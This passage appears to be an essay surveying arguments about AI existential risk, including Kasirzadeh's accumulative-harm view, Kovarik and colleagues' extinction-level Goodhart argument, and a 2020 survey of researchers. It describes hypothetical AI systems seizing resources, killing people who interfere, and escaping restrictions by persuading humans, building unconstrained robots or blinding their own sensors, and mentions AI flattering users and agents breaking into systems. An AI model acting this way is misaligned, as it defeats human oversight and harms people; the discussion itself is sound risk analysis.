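Kasirzadeh thinks the debate has focused too much on sudden disasters. Ord, for example, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into people's homes through smart fridges and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. A country might survive any one of these, but they make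 each other worse. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will find it harder to respond to a blackout.

Whether harm accumulates depends on how fast society recovers. Suppose a country starts with 100 points of resilience, loses ten in each crisis and regains eight before the next. After 20 crises it has 60 left. A shock that removes 70 points would now destroy it, although it could have survived the same shock at the start. If the country regained all ten points each time, it could go through any number of small crises and still survive the shock.

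This route to catastrophe doesn't depend on power-seeking AI, so it would be an exception to Mau's conclusion. It also differs from Christiano's scenario, where the figures look excellent and nothing visibly collapses. Most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's example have little to do with Goodhart's law, since a criminal who hijacks a fridge isn't pursuing a bad proxy. But bad measures could add to the strain, for example by filling journals with unreliable findings or hiding the state of hospitals.

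Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total does a great deal. The comparison makes it plausible that small harms could accumulate, but an imagined future isn't evidence of how likely that is. The hardest claim to support is that a collapse would be permanent. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War within a few decades. A worldwide collapse would be harder to recover from, because no country would be left to send help, but that doesn't make recovery impossible.

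In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about surviving AI should consider more ways an existential threat could arise.

On a more modest view, bad measures raise the risk of other catastrophes without being one themselves. Clarke gives the example of a health algorithm that minimises deaths in the short term. In a pandemic it might recommend a complete lockdown, which could cause more deaths in the long run by harming mental health and the economy.

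A measure that does only moderate harm itself could still have a large effect on existential risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody releases a virus capable of killing everyone, and health authorities have a 90% chance of containing it. The risk of extinction is then 0.2%. If years of pursuing the wrong target have reduced their chance of containing it to 80%, the risk doubles to 0.4%.

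This view is easier to defend than the others because it requires neither lock-in nor AI that resists correction. Abolishing the target the following year could be too late to prevent the harm. But these figures are invented, and nobody knows how large the effect is. A good target, such as one for how quickly laboratories report unusual infections, could reduce the same risk.

### Goodhart's law and extinction

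The most extreme claim is that almost any goal we could write down would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it far enough. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". They don't say whether they believe it, but they set out an argument for it and ask how anyone could test that argument.

The argument begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what we want, since ideas like "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in physical terms. An AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. It could get the materials and energy for this by taking apart almost anything, including things people need to survive. It might also kill people first to stop them from interfering.

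Restrictions would not hold a powerful enough system. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without those orders, or damage its own cameras so that it no longer saw the chalk. It might also find a trick its designers never thought of.

This argument supports Mau's way of classifying the danger. People die because the system gathers resources and overcomes opposition, as power-seeking AI does, not because of the smiling pictures themselves.

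Nobody should test the claim directly, since an experiment that confirmed it would kill everyone. Even indirect experiments may require AI powerful enough to be dangerous. That leaves theoretical models, but a useful model has to include whatever the argument depends on. For example, if somebody says that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, we can't check this with a model in which the Moon stands still.

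Kovarik and colleagues apply the same test to models of AI. A suitable model can't treat human happiness as a ready-made quantity, because the argument starts from the difficulty of defining it. The AI must be able to take apart virtually anything in the modelled world, extinction must be a possible outcome, and there must be at least one way around any restrictions. The modellers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. For a rigorous proof, the model has to be simple enough for experts to work out the best strategy for each goal, and every other condition makes that harder.

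The school with 100 hours of teaching meets almost none of these conditions. Its value is a simple formula, nobody can dismantle the building for parts, and its value can't fall below 10. The example shows why a target can do harm, but it is no evidence about extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also takes the list of things people care about as given, so it can't settle the question either.

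Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. They see some hope in dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models could answer separately. Sceptics therefore can't cite the lack of a convincing model as proof that the danger is imaginary, though the difficulty of testing the claim isn't evidence for it either.

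Even if the claim is true, it may never matter in practice, because it covers only the limit of extreme optimisation. Virtually every goal could be deadly at that limit, but reaching it might take more power than any AI will ever have. The claim also doesn't cover milder optimisation, such as a hospital cutting its waits from 18 months to six.

Updating the goal along the way would probably help, but Kovarik and colleagues warn that it wouldn't fully solve the problem. A system that people keep correcting through feedback is, in effect, trying to maximise human approval over a long period, and it could pursue that goal too far as well.

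### What researchers thought in 2020

An online survey in August 2020 asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Of those researchers, 75 replied. The scenarios were a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, a group of influence-seeking systems that fail catastrophically, the pursuit of easily measured goals, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

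The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These are shares of the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, not the chances that each scenario will happen. Somebody who thinks the total risk is 10%, and attributes 12% of it to the scenario about easily measured goals, gives that scenario a 1.2% chance. If they thought the total risk was 1%, the same share would give it a 0.12% chance.

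The question about easily measured goals excluded cases where either of the two AI-takeover scenarios also occurred. A respondent who fully accepted Mau's objection should therefore have given this scenario a probability close to zero. The median suggests that many respondents thought it could happen on its own, unless they overlooked the exclusion. But the question described people permanently losing "some influence over the future", which could be a much smaller loss than losing most of humanity's potential.

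Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed widely. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

Most of the researchers worked at organisations that study the dangers of AI, and someone who thinks the dangers are small is less likely to take such a job. This matters less than it would in a survey about the total risk, because everyone had to assume that a catastrophe had occurred. But respondents may have favoured scenarios that their colleagues had written about, and we don't know what the 60 people who didn't reply would have said. Christiano's scenario also looks more like ordinary life than a sudden takeover does,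 which may make it seem more likely than it is.

The high figure for "other" suggests that the five scenarios left out a lot. Wei Dai had argued in a comment on Christiano's post that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to cover most of the risk. One of his examples was people who use AI to build their own idea of utopia and get it badly wrong. That could happen even if the AI did exactly what they asked.

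The survey is six years old, so its respondents had not seen ChatGPT flatter its users or AI agents break into another company's systems during a test. Opinions in the field can change quickly, since 69% of respondents said they had become less worried about a single hostile AI since they started working on the subject. No newer survey seems to divide the risk among the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether researchers would now give more or less weight to easily measured goals.
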